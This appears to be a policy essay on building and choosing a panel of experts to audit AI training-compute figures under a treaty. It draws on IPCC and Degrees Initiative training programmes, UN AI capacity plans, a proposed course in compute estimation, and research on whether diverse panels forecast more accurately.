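A selection rule can only pick people who already have the skills. Training could increase their number, and two programmes in climate science have run long enough to suggest how well it works. The IPCC's Chapter Scientists are junior researchers who help author teams. The Degrees Initiative, a British non-profit, pays scientists in the global South to study solar geoengineering, a field that a few rich countries dominate. There are many plans to train AI experts, but hardly any track record to judge them by.

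### The IPCC's Chapter Scientists

The IPCC officially created the role of Chapter Scientist for its fifth assessment, finished in 2014, as one of several measures to improve quality control after errors in the fourth. Chapter Scientists compile references, help with figures, track replies to reviewers and look for inconsistencies between chapters, according to *Early Career Researchers* (2022), a chapter in Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme's book on the IPCC. They also help trace statements to their evidence, which is close to what an auditor of compute figures does.

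For years, the way the IPCC recruited Chapter Scientists, who assist Coordinating Lead Authors, limited who could take part. In Working Groups I and II, Coordinating Lead Authors hired their own assistants, often people they knew locally who worked at the same institution in a developed country. Working Group III ran an open call for researchers in developing countries, but the work was voluntary and could take up to 30% of their time. In 2019 the Panel agreed to let its scholarship fund support Chapter Scientists from developing countries, as long as this did not harm the scholarships.

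The seventh assessment has a much better-funded scheme. Wellcome, a British foundation that supports health research, is paying for stipends, equipment and travel over four years. The International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste runs the scheme with the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. They chose 57 people from 28 countries out of more than 5,000 applicants, according to ICTP's *Global Climate Excellence*. Women make up 53% of the group. By region, 49% of the group come from Asia, 28% from Africa, 19% from Latin America and 4% from Oceania.

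There were about 90 applicants per place, and several Coordinating Lead Authors said the applications were so good that they struggled to make a shortlist. In climate science, at least, many qualified people in developing countries want this work if it is funded.

It is less clear whether Chapter Scientists go on to become authors. All the Chapter Scientists who worked on the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming contributed enough to be credited as Contributing Authors, even though their jobs were administrative. However, the Bureau does not select Contributing Authors. There seems to be no count of former Chapter Scientists who later became Lead Authors. Fred Kucharski, a climate scientist at ICTP, expects that some of the current group could become Lead Authors in future assessments.

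Engineering for Change's recruitment call, *Join the IPCC AR7 Author Teams as a Chapter Scientist*, advertised a 48-month post starting in November 2025. The IPCC expects to approve the last report of the cycle in late 2029, so the first Lead Authors from this group of chapter scientists would probably take their seats in the 2030s.

The IPCC started a scholarship programme in 2009 with its share of the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize. By 2021 the programme had supported 90 postgraduate and postdoctoral researchers from developing countries, and outside foundations had paid for 86 of them. Governments repeatedly asked the IPCC to follow up on the scholars' progress and link them more closely to its work, but little seems to have changed before 2018. For almost three years the fund had no active board of trustees.

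A compute panel could learn more from the UN's biodiversity panel, where training is part of the mandate. Its fellows have a role equal to a Lead Author's, with a mentor and a yearly workshop. A Chapter Scientist at the IPCC who spends four years formatting references will learn how a panel runs, but not how to rerun an estimate. The IPCC's informal arrangement also exposes Chapter Scientists to overwork, because the senior author who sets their tasks has far more power than they do.

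### The Degrees Initiative

Solar geoengineering, or solar radiation modification, means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody does it at scale, and most of the modelling comes from a few rich countries. The Degrees Initiative pays researchers in low- and middle-income countries to study how it would affect their regions.

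In 2018, under an earlier name, it made its first grants, which totalled a little over $400,000 for eight teams, or roughly $50,000 each. The teams mostly worked with output from simulations that American climate modellers had already run and shared, so they needed local knowledge and time more than supercomputers. A team could compare a simulated future with warming alone to one in which reflected sunlight offsets the warming, and work out how rainfall or drought would change at home.

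In August 2025 the Degrees Initiative announced that 14 researchers it funds would work on the IPCC's seventh assessment (*14 Degrees-funded researchers will help to produce the next IPCC climate report*, 2025). Eight are Lead Authors, five are Review Editors and one is a Coordinating Lead Author. The researchers work in nine countries, and half work in Africa. Four are on the chapter about stabilising temperatures after an overshoot. Including earlier assessments, 27 Degrees-funded researchers have been IPCC authors or editors.

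The fourteen Degrees researchers make up 5% of the 280 authors Carbon Brief found at institutions in the global South, a large share for one small funder. But Degrees probably cannot take credit for most of those seats. Its researchers were already working in fields such as hydrology, atmospheric chemistry and anthropology, and added geoengineering to that work. Govindasamy Bala of the Indian Institute of Science is serving on his third assessment, and two others are vice-chairs of Working Group I. People like these would have been strong candidates anyway, and there is no comparison group of similar scientists without grants.

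The programme is weak evidence that grants create new experts, but fairly good evidence that small grants can give established scientists a second speciality. The latter may be more useful for compute forecasting, because a statistician or machine-learning researcher could learn to estimate training compute much faster than a new student.

Critics object that the funders set the agenda. Degrees pays only for research on geoengineering, a contested technology, and southern scientists' participation may make it look more widely accepted than it is. Andy Parker, the founder and chief executive of Degrees, says the grants exist so that researchers can "ask their own questions", and the funder says it wants an informed southern voice in the debate, whether or not it is favourable. Both points can be true, because a grantee may conclude that geoengineering would harm West Africa's rainfall but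 cannot use the money to study irrigation instead, even if that might be more useful.

The objection would apply to a compute programme too. The most likely donors are philanthropies that already pay for research on AI risk, AI companies, and governments with an AI industry to protect. A donor that wants a strict cap could teach trainees the methods that give the fastest efficiency gains, and a company could teach those that give the slowest. Several donors with opposed interests would be better than one, if trainees learn the rival methods and can publish results their funders dislike.

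### AI funds and plans in late 2026

The biggest plan is a Global Fund on AI, which a UN advisory body recommended in September 2024. The fund would give every country a minimum level of skills, computing, data and models, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The UN's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) set out ways to pay for it. In New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres put the target at $3 billion, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). He described this as less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations in India.

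In July Guterres promised to present recommendations soon, and the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, urged governments to set up the fund (South Centre, *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026*, 2026). According to a UN report that allAfrica (2026) republished, the fund was still a proposal on 23 November, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

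Money is the obvious difficulty. *IHP News 898* (International Health Policies, 2026), a global health newsletter, reports that official development aid fell by 23% in 2025 and that the UN development system's revenue may fall by 21% by 2027. The United States voted against the UN's AI panel, so it seems an unlikely donor. Waiting for this fund could delay a compute programme for years.

Plans for shared computing are at a similar stage. Participants at a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, that November proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). In Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, Shikha Gitau estimates that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU hours a year, or about 285 chips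 running around the clock.

Networks and fellowships are further along. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-backed network on AI capacity-building by July 2026, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The United Nations University has a research network with a training track, and 72% of the network's members come from the global South. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists on its AI site a fellowship that applies machine learning and mapping to problems such as poverty and disaster response, and a six-month programme that teaches officials from Africa and small island states to assess the ethics of AI projects.

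China has made capacity-building a main theme of its AI diplomacy. It sponsored a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2024, and its government promises equal rights and shared benefits for all countries. Third World Network contrasts this vision with American deregulation. Chinese laboratories know a great deal about saving compute, so a Chinese course could be valuable. But it might also teach contestable measures, such as the index of capability per FLOP that favours small training runs, so trainees would also need to see the American estimates.

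None of these programmes appears to teach compute forecasting or threshold auditing. The UN's 2025 financing report describes three kinds of expertise that countries need: building new models, adapting existing ones and using AI tools at work. These do not include checking a developer's figures. People who can do that probably learned mostly by working at the few organisations that already do it.

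The closest match is training in how to test finished models. The UN panel's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* (UN Innovation Network, November 2026) recommends that countries work with native speakers to build tests in their own languages. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which launched in New Delhi in February, wants safety research to include more organisations from the Global South, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). This work matters for public safety, but a tester who finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice in Tigrinya does not learn from that how much compute was used to build it.

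The panel also advises countries that they can benefit from AI without building frontier models, by adapting open models with rented computing and local data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). This is sensible advice for a health ministry, but it is awkward for a compute panel because it steers money away from frontier models, the one part of the field that panel would regulate. The common framework for evaluating frontier models proposed in NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) might be a better place to train experts for a compute panel, if governments ever adopt it.

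### What an auditing course would contain

A useful course would teach trainees to judge whether to believe a developer's declaration. Most of the material is free. Epoch AI publishes its list of models, Pilz and colleagues describe how they built their dataset of large clusters, and many developers of open models still report their chips, parameters and training text.

The first exercise could be blind estimation. The instructor picks open models with published training compute and gives trainees all the other information about each model. Trainees estimate the FLOP, then compare their estimates with the published figures. After thirty or forty models, each trainee would know their typical error and whether they tend to guess high or low, which few professional estimators know about their own work.

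Next would come reconciling two methods that disagree. Suppose a developer reports 20,000 H100 chips running for 45 days at 35% of full speed:

2 × 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 3.9 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The same developer reports a model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 12 trillion tokens:

6 × 2 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The model accounts for only about half the compute. If nothing else had run on the chips, they would have been running at 19% of full speed, not 35%. The gap could have an innocent explanation, such as failed runs that staff had to restart or extra training after the main run, or it could come from a second, undeclared model. Trainees would have to decide which records to ask for, and in what order.

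In the third part, trainees would replicate existing studies. They could refit the 2024 study of algorithmic efficiency, choosing among its 90 or so equations before seeing the results, or decide for themselves whether to keep the LLaMA 3.1 models in the newer study. If teams in Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta did this separately, the spread in their answers would show governments how much the estimates depend on judgement, and a panel could use that result immediately.

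Trainees could also review the panel's drafts in groups, as early-career scientists already do with IPCC drafts. In *Engagement of early career researchers in collaborative assessments of IPCC reports*, Moreno-Ibáñez, Casado and colleagues write that reviewers from varied countries and disciplines can ease senior researchers' workload and counteract some of their biases. Group review costs very little. In October 2025 CLARE, a British and Canadian research programme on climate adaptation, helped run an online course on becoming an IPCC reviewer.

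Estimating from public data needs only a laptop. Experiments such as training the same small model with older and newer methods need only a few chips. Eight H100s running for a month at 40% of full speed perform about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the 10^22 level at which MIRI's draft treaty would begin monitoring. That is 5,760 GPU hours, or 0.2% of Gitau's estimate for Africa, which a regional pool could easily spare. But experiments of this size would not teach trainees about the gains that appear only at large scale, which may matter most.

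Secondments are the hardest part to arrange. Auditors need to have seen real training logs, including crashes and restarts, and these are held by developers, cloud companies and a few public bodies such as the European AI Office. Six months at a cloud company might be the best compromise, since trainees would see usage records without being exposed to a developer's methods.

The programme could be small enough for a single foundation to start next year. Twenty teams funded at the level of the first Degrees grants would cost about $1 million, plus computing and teaching. By comparison, Epoch AI raised about $10 million in 2025, and the proposed Global Fund's target is about $3 billion.

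### Lead time

Wellcome's Chapter Scientists have four-year posts. If a compute panel relied on a four-year programme and algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.6 × 10^23 by the time the first trainees finished, and the panel would have made its most important decisions without them.

Retraining working researchers would be quicker. Someone who knows statistics and has trained models could probably learn to check a declared figure within a year, though no programme has tested this. Learning to judge which methods matter at the frontier would take longer, and might not be possible outside a frontier laboratory. So a panel should probably start with auditors from new countries and expect its efficiency specialists to stay concentrated in a few countries for several years. Starting training before governments finish negotiating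 the treaty would also help, because the negotiations could take years as well.

The course would go out of date. Trainees who learned only to count the FLOP of a main training run would miss the growing share of compute that developers use after that run. Short yearly refresher courses would be more useful than a longer initial course.

### Emigration

People who can estimate and audit training compute would be attractive to AI companies, which pay far more than universities in most countries. Some graduates would move abroad. A rough calculation suggests how much this matters. If a programme trains *n* people a year and a fraction *d* of its graduates at home leave each year, the number at home eventually settles at

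N = n / d

Suppose a region trains 20 experts a year and loses 20% of its experts each year. Its pool will level off at 100. Cutting the annual loss to 10% would raise that to 200, as would doubling the intake to 40. Money spent on keeping experts can therefore do as much as money spent on training them.

The UN's financing report suggests training people at local universities, with incentives to stay, and encouraging experts who have left to help from abroad. Some already do, including Bissyandé of the UN's AI panel, who has helped in Burkina Faso. But half of that panel's African members are professors on other continents, so keeping experts in their home countries is difficult.

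Jobs may matter more than incentives. In *Imperial researchers take leading role in major IPCC climate report*, Fredi Otto, a climate scientist at Imperial College London, says most scientists in the global South are paid to teach and deliver services, which makes it harder for them to take part in the IPCC. A trained compute auditor in Accra would face the same problem, since no employer there is likely to pay for the work. A treaty body could pay part of the salary and let people work from home, which suits estimation from public data well.

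If experts emigrated, a panel could still meet a rule based on citizenship, but their home governments would have nobody nearby to explain why the threshold had changed or to tell them when the estimate looked wrong. An expert who joined an AI developer would also fail an independence test like the EU's, at least until they left the job.

### Closed company data

Courses can only use what developers publish, and the largest developers publish less and less. Trainees would practise on open models and then have to judge closed ones. If closed laboratories have better methods, estimation techniques that work well on open models will be off by an unknown amount on closed ones, and no course would reveal the error. Practice could still help trainees recognise how uncertain they should be.

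Trained experts would still need access to companies' records, and that access may depend on nationality. The American and Chinese governments both treat frontier AI as a matter of national security, and either could refuse to let citizens of a rival or distrusted country see how its companies train their models. A panel with fifteen nationalities could then have only three or four members who had seen the evidence.

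A treaty would have to settle this in advance. It could let every qualified auditor, regardless of nationality, inspect records on the developer's premises and take away only the total FLOP and a note of any discrepancy. Governments might accept that more readily than open access, though a developer would still worry about what an inspector remembered.

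## Choosing a fifteen-member compute panel under four sets of rules

Suppose a treaty creates a compute panel with fifteen seats, and 200 people in the world can forecast compute or check the forecasts. This pool is hypothetical. The real one may be smaller but is similarly concentrated.

| Country | Experts | Of whom women |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 120 | 24 |
| China | 40 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 20 | 4 |
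| Other developed countries | 10 | 2 |
| Other developing countries | 10 | 2 |
| **Total** | **200** | **40** |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that everyone works in their country of citizenship and that skill is spread evenly across countries and between men and women. Selectors fill the seats under one of four rules. In the last row of the next table, the panel has five core experts and ten advisers.

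| Rule | US | China | UK | Elsewhere | Developing countries, including China | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise only | 9 | 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | about 4 | 3 |
| At most two per nationality | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 6 or 7 | 3 |
| Half from developing countries, no cap | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Expert core with balanced advisers | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

### How each rule fills the seats

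**Expertise only.** Selectors rank all 200 people by expertise and take the top fifteen. About one time in five, nobody from outside the US, China and the UK would get a seat.

Under the UN panel's cap of **at most two members per nationality**, the three countries that have 180 of the 200 experts can fill at most six seats. The other nine seats have to go to the remaining twenty experts, so almost half of them would have to serve. If twelve of the twenty were busy, uninterested or disqualified by a conflict of interest, the panel could not fill its seats. The cap applies to the smaller countries too, so if the twenty came from only four countries, they could fill at most eight of those nine seats.

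Only about four of the twenty are women. If the treaty also requires 40% women, or six members, two of the six capped seats would have to go to women even if all four agreed to serve. The three main countries have 36 women in the pool, so this would be easy enough, but it would take deliberate effort.

The cap also lowers the panel's average skill. If skill follows the same bell curve everywhere, the best fifteen of the 200 average about 1.9 standard deviations above the pool's mean, and the capped panel averages about 1.3. The ninth-best of twenty people is barely above average. The drop may matter less than it sounds, because everyone in the pool can check an estimate, and a panel may need several competent checkers more than the fifteen best people in the world.

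The ozone treaty's panel aims to draw **half its members from developing countries**, which here means eight seats. If selectors filled them in proportion to the pool, six would go to China and two to other developing countries. But Chinese experts could fill all eight, and the other seven would probably go to about six Americans and one Briton. The panel would then meet a goal meant to widen participation with only three nationalities.

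A cap of two would prevent this, but the panel would then need six of the ten experts from developing countries other than China. If the treaty didn't count China as developing, the panel would need eight of the ten.

**An expert core with balanced advisers.** The International AI Safety Report uses roughly this structure. The core of five would probably have three Americans, one Chinese member and one Briton. The ten advisers would all be of different nationalities, and half would be women and half would come from developing countries. Selectors could choose advisers from outside the pool of 200, including statisticians, officials or machine-learning researchers.

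This panel has the most women, but probably only one of them would be in the core. A compute panel should publish the make-up of its core separately, because a combined total can hide how few women are in it. For example, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the 2025 edition of the Safety Report as the work of 96 experts, a number that includes the advisers nominated by governments.

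### When outsiders improve an estimate

The seat counts do not reveal which panel would produce the best estimate of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose *n* members each make an estimate, and the panel takes the average. Each estimate has variance *v* (the average squared error, if the estimates are right on average), and any two members' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the average adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances and divides the total by *n*²:

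[nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v[r + (1 − r)/n]

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. With *v* = 1 and *r* = 0.6, ten insiders have a variance of 0.64 and a thousand have 0.60. Adding more insiders hardly helps because they make many of the same mistakes.

If four outsiders with a variance of 4 replace four of the ten insiders, the new members' typical error is twice as large as an insider's. If their errors are independent of everyone else's, the total is 24 for the six remaining insiders plus 16 for the outsiders, or 40. Dividing by 100 gives the panel's average a variance of 0.40, so the panel becomes more accurate even though the new members are individually less accurate.

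The result reverses if the outsiders use the insiders' data. If everyone shares one error with a variance of 0.6, and each outsider adds an independent error with a variance of 3.4, the variance of the average is 0.76. The outsiders might also magnify the shared error, for example by applying a flawed dataset more crudely. If the correlation between every pair of members is 0.6, the variance of the average is 1.26.

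| Panel of ten | Variance of the average | Typical error compared with ten insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Ten insiders | 0.64 | |
| Four outsiders with independent errors | 0.40 | 21% smaller |
| Four outsiders who inherit the shared error | 0.76 | 9% larger |
| Four outsiders, correlation of 0.6 throughout | 1.26 | 41% larger |

Outsiders help if they bring independent evidence, but coming from another country does not guarantee that. Someone in Jakarta who starts from Epoch AI's list of models will repeat its mistakes, while an American who reruns old training methods on a university's chips might not.

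If the four outsiders' errors are independent, their variance can be as high as 10 before the panel does worse than a panel of ten insiders. If their variance is 4, they still help as long as their covariance with the other members is below 0.4, which is two-thirds of the covariance among insiders.

Replacing one insider with an independent outsider cuts the variance from 0.64 to 0.56, a third of the gain from replacing four. Six insiders alone have a variance of 0.67, only slightly above the original 0.64, so losing a few insiders does little harm.

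The improvement is moderate. If a standard error of 1 means being wrong by a factor of two about the yearly efficiency gain, ten insiders would typically be wrong by a factor of 1.7, and the panel with four independent outsiders by a factor of 1.5 or 1.6.

All these numbers depend on assumptions. The correlation of 0.6 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. The calculation also weights all members equally and assumes they don't influence one another.

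### What experiments and simulations add

The best-known argument for diverse groups is a simulation and theorem in Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They found that a randomly chosen team did better than a team of the best individual performers. Their explanation is that the best performers in a large pool tend to resemble one another, so they get stuck in the same places.

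In the simulation, a problem is a loop of 2,000 points with random heights, and higher points are better answers. Each problem-solver is a list of three step lengths and moves ahead by one of them whenever that leads to a higher point. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can climb any higher. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports 1,000 runs of a version of this simulation with teams of nine. The random team won 97.6% of the runs, but by a small margin, with average scores of 94.82 and 92.53.

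In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacks both the theorem and the simulation. She points out that the theorem is false as stated because it omits a necessary condition, and argues that it becomes trivial once corrected. The theorem allows unlimited copies of each problem-solver, and several copies do no better than one. If there are six types, fifty random picks will almost certainly include all six, while the "fifty best" of 10,000 picks will all be copies of the single best type, so it is no surprise that the random group does better. Human experts aren't copies of one another, and a compute panel can't include the same expert more than once.

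Thompson also reran the simulation and found that groups chosen for maximum diversity did worse than typical random groups. Grim and colleagues reply that the result depends on how diversity is measured. Groups chosen to cover as many different step lengths as possible beat the random ones, which supports the original explanation.

But their own results limit what the simulation can support. On random landscapes, success on one problem doesn't predict success on the next, so the "best performers" are mostly lucky. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points similar in height, skill carried over between problems. Once the landscape was smooth enough, teams of top performers won, again narrowly. Diverse teams regained their advantage when there were many more step lengths to choose from. Top performers also did relatively better in smaller teams. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group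 problem solving* goes further, concluding that models of this kind cannot reliably show when diversity beats ability.

Efficiency estimation is probably one of the smoother problems, since someone who can estimate last year's gain will find it easier to estimate this year's. The simulation therefore provides poor support for choosing a compute panel at random or by nationality.

### Small groups of good forecasters

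Studies of actual estimates are more useful. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) compared three ways to use a group of judges: follow the one with the best record, average everyone's estimates, or average the estimates of a few of the best. It used 40 sets of experimental data, with nearly 1,400 participants, and about 28,000 professional forecasts of six American economic indicators between 1969 and 2009.

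In the economic data, averaging everyone's forecasts gave errors 21% smaller than the average forecaster's. Following the most accurate forecaster from the previous period gave errors only 15% smaller. Averaging the three most accurate gave errors 25% smaller, which was significantly better than averaging everyone.

Past accuracy is a weak guide to who will be the best forecaster. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of roughly 50 economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey in the second half of 2005, but in the next half-year Sohn's forecasts ranked 34th for growth and 32nd for inflation. A few good forecasters are easier to identify than the best one, and their errors partly cancel out.

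This supports a small expert core, but choosing its members would be difficult. Mannes and colleagues could rank forecasters by their past accuracy. Hardly any such records exist for compute forecasters, so selectors would have to rely on reputation, which probably favours people at well-known American organisations. The blind-estimation exercise proposed for trainees would help, because selectors could rank a newcomer from Nairobi and an established researcher from San Francisco on the same test.

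The right mix of insiders and outsiders also depends on the size of the group. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* shows mathematically that the most accurate type of forecaster should be in the majority in a small group, while the type whose errors overlap least should dominate a large one. With the invented variances above, the best mixes are:

| Size of group | Insiders | Independent outsiders | Variance |
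|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.35 |

A core of three insiders and two independent outsiders would therefore do better than ten insiders. If the treaty adopted the fourth rule, this core would also be better than the top five people in a ranking.

Experimental evidence supports including less accurate people whose errors differ from those of the rest of the group. In *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, some participants made intuitive judgements and others analytical ones. In one experiment, the analytical judgements were individually more accurate, but a mixed crowd was more accurate than a purely analytical one.

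But a compute panel does more than estimate quantities. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that diversity matters more than individual ability for estimating a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for hard technical or mathematical problems. Averaging members' estimates works for the yearly efficiency rate, but not for searching a developer's records for an undeclared training run, where only one member needs to find it.

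### Nationality, gender and accuracy

Balance rules select people by citizenship and gender, so it matters whether these predict different judgements. The most direct test is *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, by Stephanie de Oliveira Chen and Richard Nisbett. They conclude that a small, socially diverse crowd can beat a homogeneous one only if people's social group predicts their judgement, the effect is at least moderate, and the groups' average estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Seven survey studies suggested that this rarely happens.

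The University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018) describes a study in which participants completed nine tasks, such as predicting the points in a football game and the votes for presidential candidates. The researchers averaged the answers of crowds of eight. Diverse crowds were sometimes more accurate, but typically by a small margin.

These were mostly tasks in which everyone could have similar information. Nationality could matter more for compute because Chinese members may have access to sources that Americans lack.

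The research on gender is mixed and mostly does not measure accuracy. *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas* (2022) examined 6.6 million medical papers published since 2000 and found that mixed-gender teams published substantially more novel and influential work than single-gender teams. The study is observational, so other differences between the teams may affect the result, and an influential paper is not necessarily accurate.

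*AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, a review, calls the evidence on gender diversity and team performance equivocal, and cites a study in which the link disappeared once researchers accounted for members' individual abilities. *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking* lists earlier studies of creativity that found positive effects, negative effects or none.

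Research on teams more broadly has found similar results. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) write in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* that earlier meta-analyses, which pool many studies, found only weak average effects, and that many of them did not separate situations where diversity should help from those where it is more likely to hurt.

Better accuracy is therefore a weak argument for gender balance on a compute panel. There is also no good evidence that gender balance would make the estimates worse, and selectors could find six qualified women in the invented pool under any of the four rules. The main reasons for gender balance are fairness and political acceptance, which are good enough.

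Members of mixed groups may, however, check one another more carefully. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* describes an experiment by Levine and colleagues in South East Asia and North America, in which participants traded in an artificial market in either ethnically mixed or homogeneous groups. All of them had the information needed to work out the true prices. Market prices in the mixed groups fitted the true values 58% better, according to *Hidden figures*, a paper on diversity in science. Traders in homogeneous groups were more likely to accept speculative prices.

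One plausible explanation is that people trust the judgement of others like themselves too readily. A panel of former colleagues might likewise accept a familiar efficiency figure without enough scrutiny. A trading game with known true prices is very different from a scientific panel, though, so this is only suggestive.

### A tradeoff on real forecasting panels

The closest real-world evidence comes from American state governments. In a 2014 post for the *American Journal of Political Science*, George Krause and James Douglas describe their study of the commissions that forecast tax revenue in 26 states. Like a compute panel, these commissions have to agree on one number with political consequences. They usually have three to nine members, who differ in party, method of appointment and the branch of government they represent.

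The study covered forecasts from 1987 to 2008 and found a tradeoff between size and diversity. Adding diversity to large panels reduced accuracy, and did much more harm than reducing diversity on small ones. Krause and Douglas attribute this to how hard it is to coordinate many people with different information and interests. A fifteen-member compute panel would be larger than any of these commissions, so the finding is a reason not to have all fifteen negotiate the estimate together. But party and institutional interests differ from nationality, and the study did not test international panels.

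As remedies, they suggest longer terms, so that members learn to trust each other, and having everyone rely on the same information from independent staff. Shared information would make agreement easier but could reproduce the problem in the variance calculation, because if the staff's dataset were wrong, all fifteen members would be wrong together. A compute panel could have members submit independent estimates before they see the staff's figures.

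### Bias and control of the result

The variance formula assumes that everyone's errors average out to zero over time. They may not, because AI companies, supporters of a strict treaty and governments all have an interest in how the estimate comes out.

Expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. If ten insiders share a bias of 0.5, their expected squared error rises from 0.64 to 0.89, and adding more insiders with the same bias won't remove the extra 0.25. Replacing four of them with independent, unbiased outsiders would lower the error to 0.49, or to 0.65 if the outsiders shared the insiders' bias.

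A nationality cap reduces bias only if the bias is tied to nationality, so company interests need a separate rule. In their design for the UN panel, Morse and colleagues would bar from the expert committee anyone currently employed by industry or government, along with consultants who earn significant money from either. Each working group could still include up to three experts with ties to industry. A compute panel might reasonably do the same.

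Members could also exaggerate on purpose. If the panel takes a simple average of its fifteen estimates, a member can shift the result by one unit by shifting their own estimate by fifteen. The median is harder to manipulate, because lowering an estimate that is already below the median doesn't change the result.

If eight of the fifteen members submit the same figure, that figure is the median. Expertise alone would give the US nine seats, and the half-and-half rule could give China eight, so under either rule, members from one country could together decide the result. The cap of two prevents this, which is a better technical argument for it than any claim that diversity improves accuracy.

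The expert core has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since three Americans in a core of five could set its median. Limiting the core to two Americans would reduce its skill very little, because the panel would have to replace only one person. If the replacement and one other member used their own data, the core would have the three-to-two mix that did best in the calculation.
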